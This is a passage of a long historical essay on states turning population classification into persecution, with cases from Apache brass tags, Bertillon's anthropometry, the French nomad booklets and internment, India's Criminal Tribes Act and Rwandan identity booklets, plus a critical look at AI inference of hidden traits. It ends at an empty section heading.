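# How states turned population classification into persecution, and whether AI inference of hidden traits changes the conditions

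## What it means for a state to classify people

Population classification is the sorting of a country's inhabitants into groups by race, ancestry, religion, way of life or supposed criminality. Governments mostly do it for ordinary purposes, such as collecting taxes, sharing out seats in a legislature, tracking epidemics and finding out whether discrimination is easing. Some have used the same lists and tables to expel, intern or kill the people in them. Since the mid-2010s, researchers and companies have built software that estimates traits people have never declared, which is a further reason to study how this happened. Governments once had to ask people about such traits or send someone to find out.

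### The brass tags at San Carlos

In 1884 officers on the San Carlos reservation, in what is now Arizona, completed a census of the Apaches living there. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a survey of how governments have misused population data, quotes a 1901 memoir by Charles Elliot, who arrived when the Apache men were already wearing brass identification tags. Each tribe's tags had their own shape. A letter on the tag stood for the band and a number for the man, and a set of books matched the numbers to names. Every man had to wear his tag at all times and show it on demand, or face severe punishment. Elliot found the tags very convenient, since an American who tried to remember Apache names "would soon be hopelessly lost". He describes how an officer investigating deer poaching outside the reservation called the band together, walked down the line without a word,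 read the tags and picked out the men he wanted.

That scene involves identification, classification and targeting, which are easy to confuse. Identification means establishing which individual a person is, which an officer could do by looking up the number in the book. Rubber workers in the Belgian Congo wore similar numbered tags in the early 1900s, so that overseers could check each man's daily quota. Classification means assigning a person to a group, which was the purpose of the shape and the letter. Targeting means using a classification to select people for harm or restraint. The rule about tags did this, because a man had to wear the brass, turn up for counts and stay inside the reservation because he was an Apache, whatever his conduct. The poachers are a poor example of targeting, since the officer wanted them for something he believed they had done.

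General George Crook, who commanded the Army in Arizona, introduced tags for Apaches in the 1870s and brought them back when he returned to the command in 1882. According to Access Genealogy's *Crook*, a popular history of his campaigns, he had his officers list every Apache able to bear arms, with a written description to match each tag. He told the Apaches that this would protect them, because they could prove their innocence if white men accused them of raiding. The promise had some basis, since miners, settlers and a dishonest government agent were all after reservation land, and some of them had good reason to want the Apaches in trouble. But the Army kept the roll and could use it to convict Apaches as well as to clear them.

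A state moves from classification to persecution when it severely deprives people of rights because of the group it assigns them to. The form of a record is little help in predicting whether this will happen. Seltzer and Anderson describe treaties from 1817 to 1868 between the United States and Indian nations that provided for censuses. Officials used some of the results to divide land and annuity payments fairly, and others to plan removals. The War Department's own counts of the Choctaw in 1830, the Creek in 1833 and the Eastern Cherokee in 1835 were part of the forced expulsion of those nations from their lands east of the Mississippi.

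### From a national table to a name and address

What officials can do to a group depends a good deal on how precisely their data locate its members. Seltzer and Anderson use the word macrodata for statistics about large areas such as countries, provinces, counties and big towns. Macrodata are useful for propaganda and for evaluating policies, but of little use to police trying to find individuals. For example, Seltzer and Anderson cite research by the demographer Alain Blum on the Soviet census of 1937. According to Blum, Stalin was apparently getting records on individuals from other sources by then, and his government used the census mainly to evaluate its policies, including forced migration.

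Mesodata are statistics for areas small enough to guide operations on the ground. How small the area must be depends on the place. The number of people from a minority in a small village may be all a commander needs, but a total for a large city is useless until someone breaks it down by ward or block. During the Second World War, the US Census Bureau gave military authorities on the West Coast maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. An officer could use such a map to decide which streets to send men to, but not to identify individual homes.

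To find people at their homes, a state needs microdata, the records of individuals. The richest source is usually a population register, a continuously updated official list of residents with their addresses. The Netherlands had just built a very thorough one when Germany invaded. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, who ran the registration office, had adapted it to produce separate registers of Jews and Gypsies, which gave the police lists to work from. Such lists can also come from records kept outside statistical offices. In Sri Lanka in 1983, anti-Tamil rioters apparently used lists drawn from voting and tax records to find their victims' homes and shops.

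The fourth resource is people. In late February 1942 the Census Bureau sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior technical staff, to San Francisco to help with the removal and internment of Japanese Americans. A man in his position would know how to read census tables that an outsider might misread or only partly understand. Seltzer and Anderson looked at why he and five other officials, in five countries, helped or offered to help. They thought career opportunism and professional zeal mattered more than ideology and fear in most of the twentieth-century cases. Confidentiality laws seldom cover this kind of help. They usually apply to records that identify an individual, so an agency can comply fully while handing over block maps and lending out its experts.

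### Reading character from the body

The states in these histories borrowed several of their categories from sciences whose practitioners claimed to infer a person's nature from outward signs.

Physiognomy, the oldest of these practices, means judging people's character or group membership from their face or body. The US National Library of Medicine, in an online exhibition, traces it to Greek philosophers who believed in a symmetry between soul and body. Followers of Aristotle wrote a treatise that assigned temperaments to people based partly on their resemblance to animals. By the sixteenth century, scholars generally dismissed physiognomy as occult. Giambattista della Porta revived it in 1586 with a popular illustrated book, and the Swiss theologian Johann Caspar Lavater tried to make it systematic in the 1770s.

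From the eighteenth century to the twentieth, physical anthropologists used anthropometry, the systematic measurement of the human body, to define races. They measured skulls and faces, linked the races to intelligence and morals, and ranked them with white people at the top. Police forces used the same instruments to identify people, most famously in Alphonse Bertillon's system in Paris. In 1951 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn told a New York audience that physical anthropology had until then been mainly a technique, applied in essentially the same way to races, criminals and army personnel, and had produced almost no theory. He wanted the field to study how populations evolve and to stop sorting people into types.

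Francis Galton, the English polymath who founded eugenics, wanted to improve the human stock by selective breeding. His followers used facial and bodily features, among other things, to judge who was fit to have children. In the 1870s Galton also superimposed portraits of convicts, expecting their shared features to stand out as marks of the criminal. Instead, the composite faces were better looking than the individual ones, and Galton reported that the villainous irregularities had disappeared and left only common humanity.

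Cesare Lombroso, an Italian physician, believed he could see physical signs of criminality that Galton's photographs had not shown. He measured thousands of offenders and concluded that the "born criminal" was a throwback to an earlier stage of evolution, recognisable by signs such as a sloping brow, a large jaw or a thin upper lip. Charles Goring, an English prison doctor, carried out the most thorough test of this idea and published it in 1913 as *The English Convict*, after twelve years' work on more than 3,000 prisoners. *Pioneers in Criminology XIV* (Driver, 1957) describes his method. Goring had too few figures on people outside prison to compare every trait, so he mostly compared convicts with one another. If crime showed in the body, burglars should look different from arsonists and fraudsters, and habitual offenders should have the signs more strongly than occasional ones. Across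 37 physical traits, the average correlation with type of crime was 0.107, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Chance alone would have given about 0.075. For a handful of traits, he could also compare the convicts with university students, schoolboys, soldiers and asylum patients. The only significant difference was that the convicts had slightly smaller heads than soldiers of the Royal Engineers.

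Goring found that most convicts were shorter and lighter than the general population. He argued that a weak man is less likely to escape the police, and that stature varies with social class, while the courts do not draw convicts evenly from all classes. So a real physical difference between convicts and other people can result from who gets caught.

*Head of the Convict*, a contemporary newspaper report, said that Goring had shattered Lombroso's theory. Goring had disproved its claims about faces, but he still believed in a "criminal diathesis", an inborn leaning towards crime that all men have to some degree, and he attributed it mainly to low intelligence. The disproof made little difference to policy for decades. Lombroso's ideas remained current until the Second World War, according to the National Library of Medicine, and eugenics and racial science were generally repudiated only after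 the Nazi regime had used them to justify genocide.

### Estimating what nobody has declared

A hidden trait is one that a person has not declared and no record states, such as sexual orientation, belief or disputed ancestry. Trait inference means estimating a hidden trait from other data. Clerks, doctors and border guards have long done this by eye, often using a proxy, an observable feature such as a surname that stands in for the trait.

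The statistical version begins with labelled examples, say several thousand photographs, each marked for whether the person has the trait. A training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model then gives a photograph of someone new a score, which is higher the more the photograph resembles those labelled as having the trait. An official still has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a match. The share of people above that threshold who really have the trait depends heavily on how common the trait is. Officials can use this method without a theory of brows and jaws like Lombroso's, and without anyone knowing what the score is based on, which could be the haircut or the camera angle as easily as the face.

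Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, see much of this as a revival of the old pseudoscience of physiognomy. They list models that supposedly predict crime, sexuality, political leaning, psychopathy and quality as an employee from the face, body, gait or voice. They argue that these systems do no better than random number generators and that lawmakers should ban them. Erika Mills, who introduced the library's exhibition in 2023, is more hopeful about software that reads the body, at least for medical diagnosis. Stark and Hutson's moral case may well not depend on the comparison to random number generators, which is an empirical claim and needs checking for each trait. Some of the researchers they criticise report that their models beat human judges.

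The effect of AI inference depends largely on the kind of trait. Where religion is already in the register, a government has nothing to infer, and software only saves it time. Where someone conceals a trait, the person knows a fact that the official does not. A model can be right or wrong about that fact, and a correct inference exposes the person. In other cases the state has invented the category, or has made a loose one fixed and official, as Belgian administrators did in Rwanda when they registered people as Hutu or Tutsi. The "born criminal" also belongs in this group. Here the model has no independent fact to find. It learns from labels that officials supplied, so high accuracy means only that it agrees with the officials. Real cases can be mixed. A model trained on photographs of convicts learns from a genuine legal status, but Goring's point about who gets caught applies to it in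 full.

### Six questions, and the evidence for answering them

The histories differ so much in scale and period that comparing them needs a fixed set of questions:

1. Who defined the category?
2. Did the records name the people in it and show where to find them?
3. Who could obtain the records?
4. What legal consequences followed from belonging to the category?
5. Could a person appeal against the classification, or leave the category?
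6. What emergency lifted the limits on how officials used the records?

At San Carlos, army officers decided which shape of tag a man wore and recorded his name, number and description in their books. The consequences were confinement, regular counts and punishment for a missing tag. Elliot mentions no way to contest an entry, though Crook promised fewer roll calls once he felt he could trust the Apaches. It is harder to say whether any limits on official power were lifted, because there were few to begin with. Crook had full control of the Indians on the reservation from the start, at a time when the Chiricahua Apaches were at war from bases in Mexico.

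Archives can show who asked for a list, who compiled it and what the police did with it. They are weaker evidence of whether the list mattered, since the same people might have died without it. Historians also tend to look where something terrible happened, and someone who studies only the registers that ended in deportation cannot say how often registers end that way. Seltzer and Anderson document ten cases and warn that the twentieth-century ones are "not necessarily representative". They also name other episodes in which the evidence against statisticians is purely circumstantial, and they expect that many of these suspicions will not be confirmed.

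Comparing two places that faced the same persecutor, only one of which had good records, gives some indication of what the records contributed, although the places are never quite alike in other respects. Experiments measure accuracy. A researcher who already knows the right answers can count how often a model gets them, but the result applies to those photographs and labels and may not hold for images from a street camera. Laboratory results also cannot establish whether a police force has bought the model or what its officers do with the scores. Finding that out requires watching the system in use, obtaining its manuals, or talking to the people it flagged. Observers who do this can often document an arrest that followed a score, but they can seldom find out how many of the scores were right.

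## Bertillon's measurements and the French register of nomads

In 1832 France stopped branding convicts with a hot iron, and its courts lost their surest way of recognising people they had already sentenced. This had become a serious handicap by the 1880s, when legislators wanted leniency for first offenders and severity for repeat offenders. A law of 1885 allowed courts to send habitual criminals to penal colonies, so anyone with a record had a strong reason to give a false name. *Alphonse Bertillon et l'anthropométrie judiciaire* (Kaluszynski, 2011) describes how the authorities planted informers in cells and paid prison guards five francs for each repeat offender they recognised. The Paris police also had some 60,000 photographs, but they filed most of them alphabetically by name, which didn't help them identify someone who had changed his name.

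Alphonse Bertillon joined the Paris police in March 1879 as a clerk who wrote out descriptions of the accused. He came from a family of statisticians and had dropped out of medical school, where he had measured skeletons. That October he proposed identifying prisoners by measuring their bones. The prefect of police thought Bertillon was mad. The next prefect gave him two assistants and three months to identify one repeat offender, and on 15 December 1882 they began measuring everyone brought to the police cells.

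The method relies on the fact that the skeleton's dimensions hardly change after the age of about twenty and vary a great deal from one person to another. The operator used calipers and a sliding gauge to measure the length and breadth of the head, the lengths of the left middle finger and left foot, and the cubit, which runs from the elbow to the fingertips. He wrote the figures on a card with whatever name the prisoner gave.

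### Sorting the cards

A clerk had to be able to find a prisoner's card without knowing his name. Bertillon therefore divided each measurement into small, medium and large, and set the boundaries so that each class held about a third of the cards. The clerk went to the section of the filing cabinet for the prisoner's head length, then to the part of it for his head breadth, and so on through the finger, the foot and the cubit. These five measurements produced 243 compartments, so a file of 60,000 cards would average about 247 cards in each. Further splits, by height or eye colour for example, could leave a bundle small enough to go through by hand.

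This sum is right only if the measurements are independent, but people with long forearms tend to have long fingers and feet too. Francis Galton made this objection. In 1888 he published a way of calculating how closely two measurements are related, and put the correlation between the forearm (cubit) and the middle finger at about 0.85. If both lengths follow a bell curve, a correlation that high puts about a quarter of all the cards in the compartment for "large" on both measurements and another quarter in the one for "small" on both. Each would hold a ninth if the measurements were independent. The compartments for long forearms and short fingers would be almost empty. For a big man, the clerk therefore had to search many more than 1/243 of the cards.

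Borderline measurements added to the work. If a head measured close to the limit between medium and large, a small measuring error could put the card in the wrong compartment, so a careful clerk had to check both compartments. If all five measurements were borderline, he had to check 32.

The system still worked. *L'identification, pratique constructrice de l'Etat* (Kaluszynski 2009) reports that Bertillon's staff recognised 49 of the 7,336 people they measured in 1883, and 241 people in 1884. The share recognised rose from 0.7 per cent to about 1.9 per cent. A growing file should produce such a rise, since the staff could only recognise people they had measured before. The figures don't show how many old offenders they missed.

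The measurements' main weakness in court was that they could rule a man out but could not prove who he was. Identical twins might have the same figures. Bertillon added standard photographs from the front and side, a coded description of the face, and a record of scars and tattoos. Fingerprints then solved the problem more simply. William Herschel, a British administrator in Bengal, reported in 1880 that he had used them successfully, and Galton worked on how to classify them. The ridges form before birth and keep their pattern for life. Taking prints needs less skill than measuring a skull, and it works on children, whose measurements change as they grow. A burglar may also leave prints at the scene.

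### From thieves to anarchists

Bertillonage was a method of identification. A clerk who found a matching card learned that the prisoner was probably a man the police had measured before, but learned nothing about his temperament. Bertillon admired the Italian criminologists, according to Kaluszynski, but the work of his office did not depend on their theories. People who believed those theories could still use his photographs. Cesare Lombroso studied 41 Parisian anarchists with Bertillon at the police offices and announced in 1891 that 31 per cent of them belonged to the criminal type.

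Between 1889 and 1894, a period that included a series of bombings, the police measured, photographed and made files on hundreds of anarchists. Some were bombers, including Ravachol, whose arrest in 1892 was one of Bertillon's best-known successes. Others were journalists, seamstresses and a well-known art critic, and the police soon released many of those they had picked up in raids. The police might open a file on an anarchist because of his opinions or the company he kept, rather than an alleged crime such as theft, so the files now classified people as well as identifying them.

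In 1886 Louis Herbette, the head of the prison administration, suggested that the method could also be used for soldiers, travellers or the inhabitants of a whole region. Its broadest purpose, he wrote, was to "fix the human personality". France did not measure its whole population, but it eventually required nomads to carry their measurements wherever they went, even if they had committed no crime.

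### The law of 16 July 1912

Travelling people in France included Roma, Sinti, Gitans of Spanish origin, Yenish families from the German-speaking borderlands, and pedlars and seasonal workers unconnected to these groups. Newspapers blamed them for theft, disease and spying. On 20 March 1895 gendarmes, the military police of the countryside, surrounded camps all over France at the same hour and recorded names and places of origin. The commission that examined the results reported more than 400,000 people on the roads, including 25,000 "nomads" travelling in groups in caravans.

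Prefects, who represented the central government in each department, complained that they had no legal means of dealing with "nomads". One wrote in 1907 that a group he expelled at one end of his department could come back in at the other, and that he could not arrest people without a specific offence. Filhol (2010) records in *La France contre ses Tsiganes* that newly created mobile police brigades, without waiting for new powers, photographed 7,790 "nomads" and entered them in a file between March 1908 and July 1909.

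Parliament spent five years on a law, mainly because nobody could define the people it was aimed at. Hubert (2016) recounts in *Les réglementations anti-tsiganes en France et en Allemagne, avant et pendant l'Occupation* that everyone claimed to recognise a Tsigane, or Gypsy, on sight, but no one could produce a legally valid description. Some members proposed a racial test, but Parliament rejected it on the principle that French law dealt only with individuals and their offences. It used the travelling way of life as a proxy instead, and divided travelling people into three categories. Pedlars with a fixed home only had to declare their trade. French fairground traders without a fixed home needed an identity booklet with photographs. Everyone else without a fixed home was a "nomad", whatever their nationality and even if they had money or claimed to have a profession.

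The law defined nomads as the travelling people left over from its other categories, which gave officials a great deal of discretion. It did not list the fairground trades, so the prefecture decided whether a travelling musician was a trader or a nomad. While the First World War delayed enforcement, a number of Roma managed to register as traders. The Interior Ministry responded with circulars telling officials that anyone they suspected of being a Tsigane should be registered as a nomad, even if the person seemed to fit the traders' category. Parliament had refused to write an ethnic test into the law, but the circulars introduced one based on officials' impressions.

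From the age of 13, every nomad had to carry an anthropometric booklet. It listed height, arm span, the length and breadth of the head, the width across the cheekbones, and the lengths of the right ear, two fingers of the left hand and the left forearm from elbow to fingertip. It also held two photographs and the holder's fingerprints, which were replacing Bertillon's measurements as a way to identify people. The holder had to get the booklet stamped on entering and leaving each commune, the smallest unit of local government. A family that reached a village after the town hall had closed was breaking the law, and many families took to stopping outside built-up areas.

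The head of the family carried a second, collective booklet. It recorded how everyone in the group was related, along with births, marriages, divorces and deaths, and it held the photographs and fingerprints of children too young for booklets of their own. The family's vehicles had to display a special plate, and the booklet listed its number. The law classified people by how they lived, but according to the Shoah Memorial's *The internment of the Nomads, a French history (1940-1946)*, an account based on a 2018 exhibition in Paris, the children of booklet holders inherited the category and could not leave it without the prefecture's permission.

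A 1926 decree required prefectures to record each booklet in duplicate, with one copy for their own archives and one for a central office at the Interior Ministry. In August 1939 the head of the nomad section there spoke of 36,000 files. Historians have never found the central file, so they cannot check how many of its entries were out of date or who in Paris consulted it during the war.

### House arrest, by French decision

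France had used a war against travelling people before. In 1914 the French authorities began interning Romani and Yenish families from Alsace and Lorraine, many of whom held papers showing that they had chosen French nationality after Germany annexed the region in 1871. *Un camp de concentration français* (Filhol, 2006) lists "undefined nationality", suspected spying and moving about at night without permission among the official grounds for arrest. The camp at Crest, in the south-east, held 268 men, women and children, and the last of them left in July 1919, eight months after the armistice.

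In October 1939, with France again at war, a general used emergency powers to forbid nomads to travel in eight western departments. On 6 April 1940 President Albert Lebrun extended the ban to all of mainland France for the duration of the war. Nomads had fifteen days to report to the police, who would send them to a place where they had to live under surveillance. The penalty for disobeying was one to five years in prison. The Third Republic, a parliamentary democracy, made this decision a month before the German invasion.

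The decree's stated purpose was to stop nomads from observing troop movements and reporting them to enemy agents. In a circular later that month, the ministry also hoped that a settled life would teach some of them the habit of regular work. The minister rejected camps because they would be expensive and would bring together bands that his police had struggled to break up.

The decree applied to people defined as nomads by the 1912 law, and the circular extended it to anyone who should have had a booklet. Gendarmes counted the nomads in their area, and prefects assigned them to communes. It is hard to say how much the names on file mattered. In the Vendée the prefect assigned 110 people by name, but Hubert found that most orders left names out so that the police could arrest more people. However, gendarmes generally looked only for nomads they had already counted, and families who left the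 department at the right moment often escaped. In February 1941, only 40 of the 58 people assigned to Brignoles, in Provence, were there.

### Internment, and who ordered it

On 4 October 1940 the German military administration ordered the internment of "Zigeuner", the German word for Gypsies, in the occupied zone. French prefects and police carried out the order and ran the camps. The German and French authorities defined this group differently. In Germany, racial researchers were assessing the ancestry of Roma and Sinti whether they travelled or not. The German instructions in France covered people without a fixed home who wandered "like Gypsies", with or without an anthropometric booklet. The Mémorial de la Shoah's *L'internement des nomades, une histoire française (1940-1946)* (2018) explains that the Vichy government, which administered France under the occupation, interpreted the order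 in the terms of the 1912 law. Gendarmes began with the families already under house arrest. They also took fairground traders, tramps and some settled people. The traders were later released, which reduced the number of people interned.

South of the demarcation line, in the zone that German troops did not occupy until November 1942, Vichy acted on its own authority. Most nomads there remained under house arrest, but Hubert, in *L'internement en France 1940-1946*, counts about 1,400 people whom Vichy interned without any German order, most of them families the Germans had expelled from Alsace and Moselle. She counts another 4,600 in the occupied zone. She reached a total far below the 30,000 that historians used to accept by going through the camp registers and taking care to count each person only once, even if they had changed camps. Since some registers are incomplete, she puts the true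 total at 6,000 to 6,500, while the Shoah Memorial gives nearly 6,700. More than 90 per cent of the internees were French nationals. Even if all the internees had been on file, they would have made up fewer than one in five of the 36,000 people on file, so being on file put a person at risk of internment but did not make it certain.

Families stayed together in the camps, and 30 to 40 per cent of the internees were children. Many went hungry, and at Moisdon-la-Rivière, in the west, people burned the floorboards of their huts to keep warm.

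Internment in France did not generally lead to Auschwitz. In December 1942 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the German police, ordered the deportation of Roma and Sinti from the Reich to Auschwitz. In March 1943 the order was extended to Belgium, the Netherlands and the two northernmost French departments, which the German command in Brussels controlled. The authorities in those two departments had neither interned travelling families nor put them under house arrest, but police now arrested them. On 15 January 1944 a train left Mechelen in Belgium for Auschwitz with 351 people, 145 of them French. The north differed from the rest of France because Himmler's order applied there. The French camps did not necessarily protect people, since the Mémorial de la Shoah notes that some of the deportees had earlier been released from them. In 1943 the Germans also deported men from the camp at Poitiers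 to Sachsenhausen and Buchenwald, both as political repression and to supply forced labour.

### The six questions

Parliament defined "nomad", but prefects and police decided who fit the definition. Their records contained people's names, physical descriptions and family ties but, unlike a population register, could not include a fixed address. The stamps and vehicle plates partly made up for this, and the decree of April 1940 filled the gap by forcing people to live at a fixed address. The Interior Ministry both kept the files and directed the police, so nobody had to obtain them from another department.

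The legal consequences grew from stamps and fines to house arrest and then the camps. People could leave the category, for example by settling down or passing as fairground traders, but officials could refuse to recognise the change. Leaving a camp for house arrest nearby required a fixed address, a job and the agreement of several authorities. In *The internment of the Gypsies in France during the Second World War*, Hubert calls release an essentially arbitrary decision that depended on the goodwill of the prefects and the Germans.

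The war led the French state to move from monitoring nomads to confining them, and the confinement outlasted the occupation. In August 1944 the new French government ordered the release of everyone held on German orders. In November the interior minister, Adrien Tixier, made an exception for nomads and required officials to examine their cases one by one. The government still regarded them as potential enemies and saw internment as a step towards making them settle. The decree of April 1940 remained in force until May 1946, and the last internee left the camp at Les Alliers, near Angoulême, on 1 June.

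The anthropometric booklet lasted until Parliament replaced it in 1969. *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Lois constitutionnelles* (Schiele, 1968), a Senate report on the new bill, compared the booklet's holders with convicts whom the courts had banned from certain places. Those convicts had been free to travel around mainland France since 1946, while nomads still needed a stamp in every commune, on arrival and departure, for the rest of their lives. The 1969 law gave nomads a new booklet, without the measurements, to be stamped once a month.

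## Colonial registers in India and Rwanda

The Criminal Tribes Act in British India classified people by the community of their birth, whereas the French law of 1912 defined nomads by how they lived. The Act, which the Governor General approved on 12 October 1871, allowed a provincial government to declare an entire community criminal. It applied at first to three territories in the north, and later versions extended it to the rest of the country.

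### How a community became criminal in law

*Postcolonial penality* (Brown, 2017) follows the Act from its origins to its replacement after independence. To apply the Act, a provincial government had to convince the Government of India that a tribe, gang or class was "addicted to the systematic commission of non-bailable offences", meaning the more serious crimes, and then publish a notice in the official gazette. Officials could then register the community's members, make them answer roll calls and forbid them to travel without a pass. They could also move a settled community, force a nomadic one to settle, or send people to a reformatory settlement. People who broke these rules could be whipped, although most of what the rules prohibited was not a crime for anybody else. For certain listed offences, a second conviction meant a compulsory seven years in prison, and a third meant transportation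 for life. Village headmen and landowners had to track registered people's movements and faced punishment if they failed.

Section 6 made the notice "conclusive proof" that the Act applied to the community named in it, so nobody could challenge the notice in court. It did not help a man to prove that he had never stolen anything, because the notice concerned his community as a whole.

James Fitzjames Stephen, the lawyer who took the bill through the legislative council, argued that ordinary criminal law was too weak to stop organised crime. The police could already prosecute thieves under the penal code, but seldom used it against these groups because they couldn't gather enough evidence. Under the Act, officials could rely on a belief about a community instead of proving a charge against a person. They were still supposed to show that the community was criminal, but they had little evidence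 for that either. In 1872 the legal department of the North-Western Provinces complained that one application contained little more than the claim that the people were "always heard of as professional thieves". Its only specific reports dated from 1853 and 1863, before the colony in question existed.

Many officials had disliked the idea from the start. The Bombay government called such measures objectionable, and an opinion from the North-Western Provinces, where the Act was to apply, compared them to the age of barbarism. *Peripheral Outlaws* (Ghosh, 2021), a study of the Indian national archives, reports that Stephen did not think Indians more inclined to crime than the English. He concluded from the figures that many parts of rural India had less crime than England, but he believed a few communities committed crime in a way unknown in Europe.

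The communities that provinces notified had little in common except a low place in society. Some Sansis lived partly by petty theft. The Koravas carried salt and other goods across the country by bullock and donkey, but this living was becoming precarious. The Minas were settled farmers in some districts, but officials elsewhere took them for roving criminals. An army recruiting manual of 1897 described the Mina as "a smart, faithful, and obedient soldier". A second part of the Act dealt with "eunuchs", a British label for hijras and other people who did not conform to the usual roles of men and women. C. A. Elliot, a secretary to the provincial government, thought these people had nothing in common with the supposed hereditary thieves and wanted separate arrangements for them.

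Brown estimates that the policy restricted more than three million people. A government committee counted just under three million within the borders of independent India, and no estimate exists for the areas that became Pakistan. A figure of 13 million also circulates, but Brown found no source or method for it. These totals do not measure how many people lived in settlements. Gandee (2018) explains in *The "Criminal Tribe" and Independence* that the restrictions varied with local priorities and the theories of crime popular at the time.

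### Risley's nasal index

Herbert Risley, a British civil servant in Bengal, began measuring Indians in 1886, fifteen years after the Act. He used similar instruments to Bertillon's, but to rank groups rather than to recognise individuals. He favoured the nasal index, which he took from the French anthropologist Paul Topinard. It is the width of the nose divided by its height, multiplied by 100. Anthropologists classed noses with an index below 70 as fine, those from 70 to 85 as medium and the rest as broad.

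Risley calculated an average for each caste. In *The Tribes and Castes of Bengal* (1891), he proposed as a law of caste in eastern India that a man's social status varies inversely with the width of his nose. He believed that fine-nosed invaders had conquered a broad-nosed population, and that a caste's rank reflected how far its ancestors had mixed. When the sociologist G. S. Ghurye re-examined the measurements in 1932, he found that the pattern fitted the United Provinces but not the country as a whole. Even there, it held only for averages, so an official could not have worked out a stranger's caste from his nose.

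Risley, who ran the 1901 census of India, had his staff rank the castes of each province by "social precedence". They based the ranking on what local people said about each caste's standing rather than on physical measurements. Caste associations petitioned for a higher place, which suggests that they expected an official ranking to affect how others treated them.

Risley's measurements came too late to have caused the Act. In 1871 Stephen quoted a district commissioner, Mr Nembhard, who said of the hereditary criminal that crime was "his trade, his caste, I may say his religion". Nembhard was describing crime as an inherited occupation. Twenty years earlier, the journalist Henry Mayhew had similarly thought that London's street sellers inherited their trade, but officials in India added caste and religion to the explanation.

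There is only weak evidence that the science helped to justify the policy later, although Risley's ideas were well known when the government strengthened the Act in 1897 and extended it across India in 1911. The officials behind the 1897 change argued that the existing law was too lenient and that they needed to reform the "rising generation", and neither argument depended on measuring anyone. Ghosh cites scholars who describe how colonial officials claimed a scientific basis for linking crime to heredity and caste. Risley's tables probably made it easier to believe that caste fixed a person's nature, but the policy had been based on that belief for years without them.

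### Whether the stereotype was older than British rule

Several historians and social scientists Ghosh discusses regard the criminal tribe as a colonial invention that served to portray Indians as delinquent and so justify British control. But the anthropologist Anastasia Piliavsky argues that the stereotype of castes who lived by robbery was already old when the British arrived. She describes some of the groups as robber-police, who both plundered and protected. Gandee gives the example of the Moghias of central India, whom landowners employed as "raider-protectors" until the nineteenth century. Brown quotes a complaint in a colonial report that landholders still employed such men and shared their booty.

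Ghosh takes neither side. She accepts the description for some groups, but points out that officials accused others on grounds as flimsy as unproductive use of land and forests. In her view, these communities were already marginal before the British came, and colonial rule changed what their marginal status involved. This position seems the most reasonable. Villagers may have long suspected a neighbouring caste of theft, and its members could lose work or be beaten as a result. Under the Act, the same suspicion could put a whole community on a register and keep it there.

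### Repeal

In 1936 Jawaharlal Nehru, who later became India's first prime minister, condemned the Act's "monstrous provisions". Members of the notified communities also asked to be freed from it. In September 1945 Kishan Datt, who led the Sansis in a Punjab village, wrote "We also aspire for freedom like our other Indian brethren" in a petition asking a provincial politician for release from the law, which had applied to his people since 1874. Madras repealed the Act in 1947 and Bombay in 1949, and the national government then appointed a committee to examine it.

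The committee travelled more than 10,000 miles by train and reported hearing the same plea everywhere. It decided that classifying people as criminals by birth was almost certainly unconstitutional. But it interviewed members of only five of the 127 tribes it had identified, and took much of its description of them from colonial police manuals. Some officials reasoned much as their predecessors had. One in Gwalior suspected the Kanjars of committing undetected crimes and concluded that the whole tribe should count as habitual offenders.

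The committee recommended a national law against habitual offenders, "without any distinction based on caste, creed or birth". It also wanted the authorities to watch people who had committed no offence, and to have the power to separate habitual offenders from their children. Thirty years earlier, a colonial inquiry had called taking children as young as four from their parents an act of inhumanity that only unavoidable necessity could justify. Parliament repealed the Criminal Tribes Act on 31 August 1952, and Brown describes its replacement as a habitual offenders law that kept much of the old system. In 2007 a United Nations committee on racial discrimination was still concerned that the new law stigmatised the same communities.

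### Identity booklets under Belgian rule

Belgium took Rwanda from Germany during the First World War. Historians using archives have corrected much of the usual account of Belgian rule, in which officials measured noses, classed anyone who owned ten cows as Tutsi, and issued ethnic identity cards that made the classification permanent.

Rwandans inherited the label Hutu, Tutsi or Twa through their fathers. People associated the Tutsi with cattle and power, the Hutu with farming, and the far less numerous Twa with hunting and pottery. But the labels also depended on wealth and position, as Vervust shows in *The Relative Importance of Ethnicity, Class and Race in Colonial Rwanda*. A rich man from a Hutu family could be Tutsi in one context and Hutu in another. European administrators, who thought of the groups as races, often assumed that people who changed labels were lying.

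In the mid-1920s the Belgians considered making Rwandans wear metal identity bracelets, similar to the brass tags at San Carlos, backed by a huge fingerprint register. They soon chose paper booklets instead, like those in the Belgian Congo, according to *Le papier conjure-t-il la menace ?* (Piton, 2019), a history of Rwandan identity papers. The historian Léon Saur, in *Rwanda*, dates their mass distribution to the second half of 1930, during the first general census of able-bodied men. Each booklet had 16 to 24 pages and served as a portable personal file. It seems to have been used mainly to identify the holder and check that he had paid his taxes. The fourth page recorded whether he was Hutu, Tutsi or Twa, as one entry among many.

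In 1944, a new model of the booklet changed the heading for this entry from "tribe" to "race". Piton warns against making too much of the change, because officials had already used "race" in other files and had probably copied "tribe" from the Congolese booklet. The new model recorded the holder's clan separately, under the Kinyarwanda word *ubwoko*. It also had space for cattle taxes, medical notes, residence permits and a firearms licence. Women had no booklets of their own, so officials listed them in their husbands' or guardians' booklets.

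Vervust found no support in the archives for the ten-cow rule. Surveys of individual hills in the late 1920s list Tutsi with three or five head of cattle, and Hutu with ten, eighteen and even forty. Officials did count cows, but they used the counts to decide how much tax someone owed, because being Tutsi was a poor guide to wealth.

Most people declared their own group. Subchiefs carried out the census and were supposed to ask for honest answers. In 1953 an administrator complained that many Hutu who had grown rich were registering as Tutsi. Local nobles could overrule such claims. In the territory of Nyanza, the recorded share of Tutsi fell by almost two percentage points between 1935 and 1936, and its administrator attributed the drop to the nobles pushing several families "of dubious origins" into the Hutu category.

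Belgian rule nevertheless made the labels matter more. The administration dismissed Hutu chiefs and favoured Tutsi for official posts and schooling, although only a minority of Tutsi benefited. A booklet with room for only one label also made it harder to be both Hutu and Tutsi. Saur finds that Rwandans still managed to change their label until independence and long afterwards.

### Keeping the entry after independence

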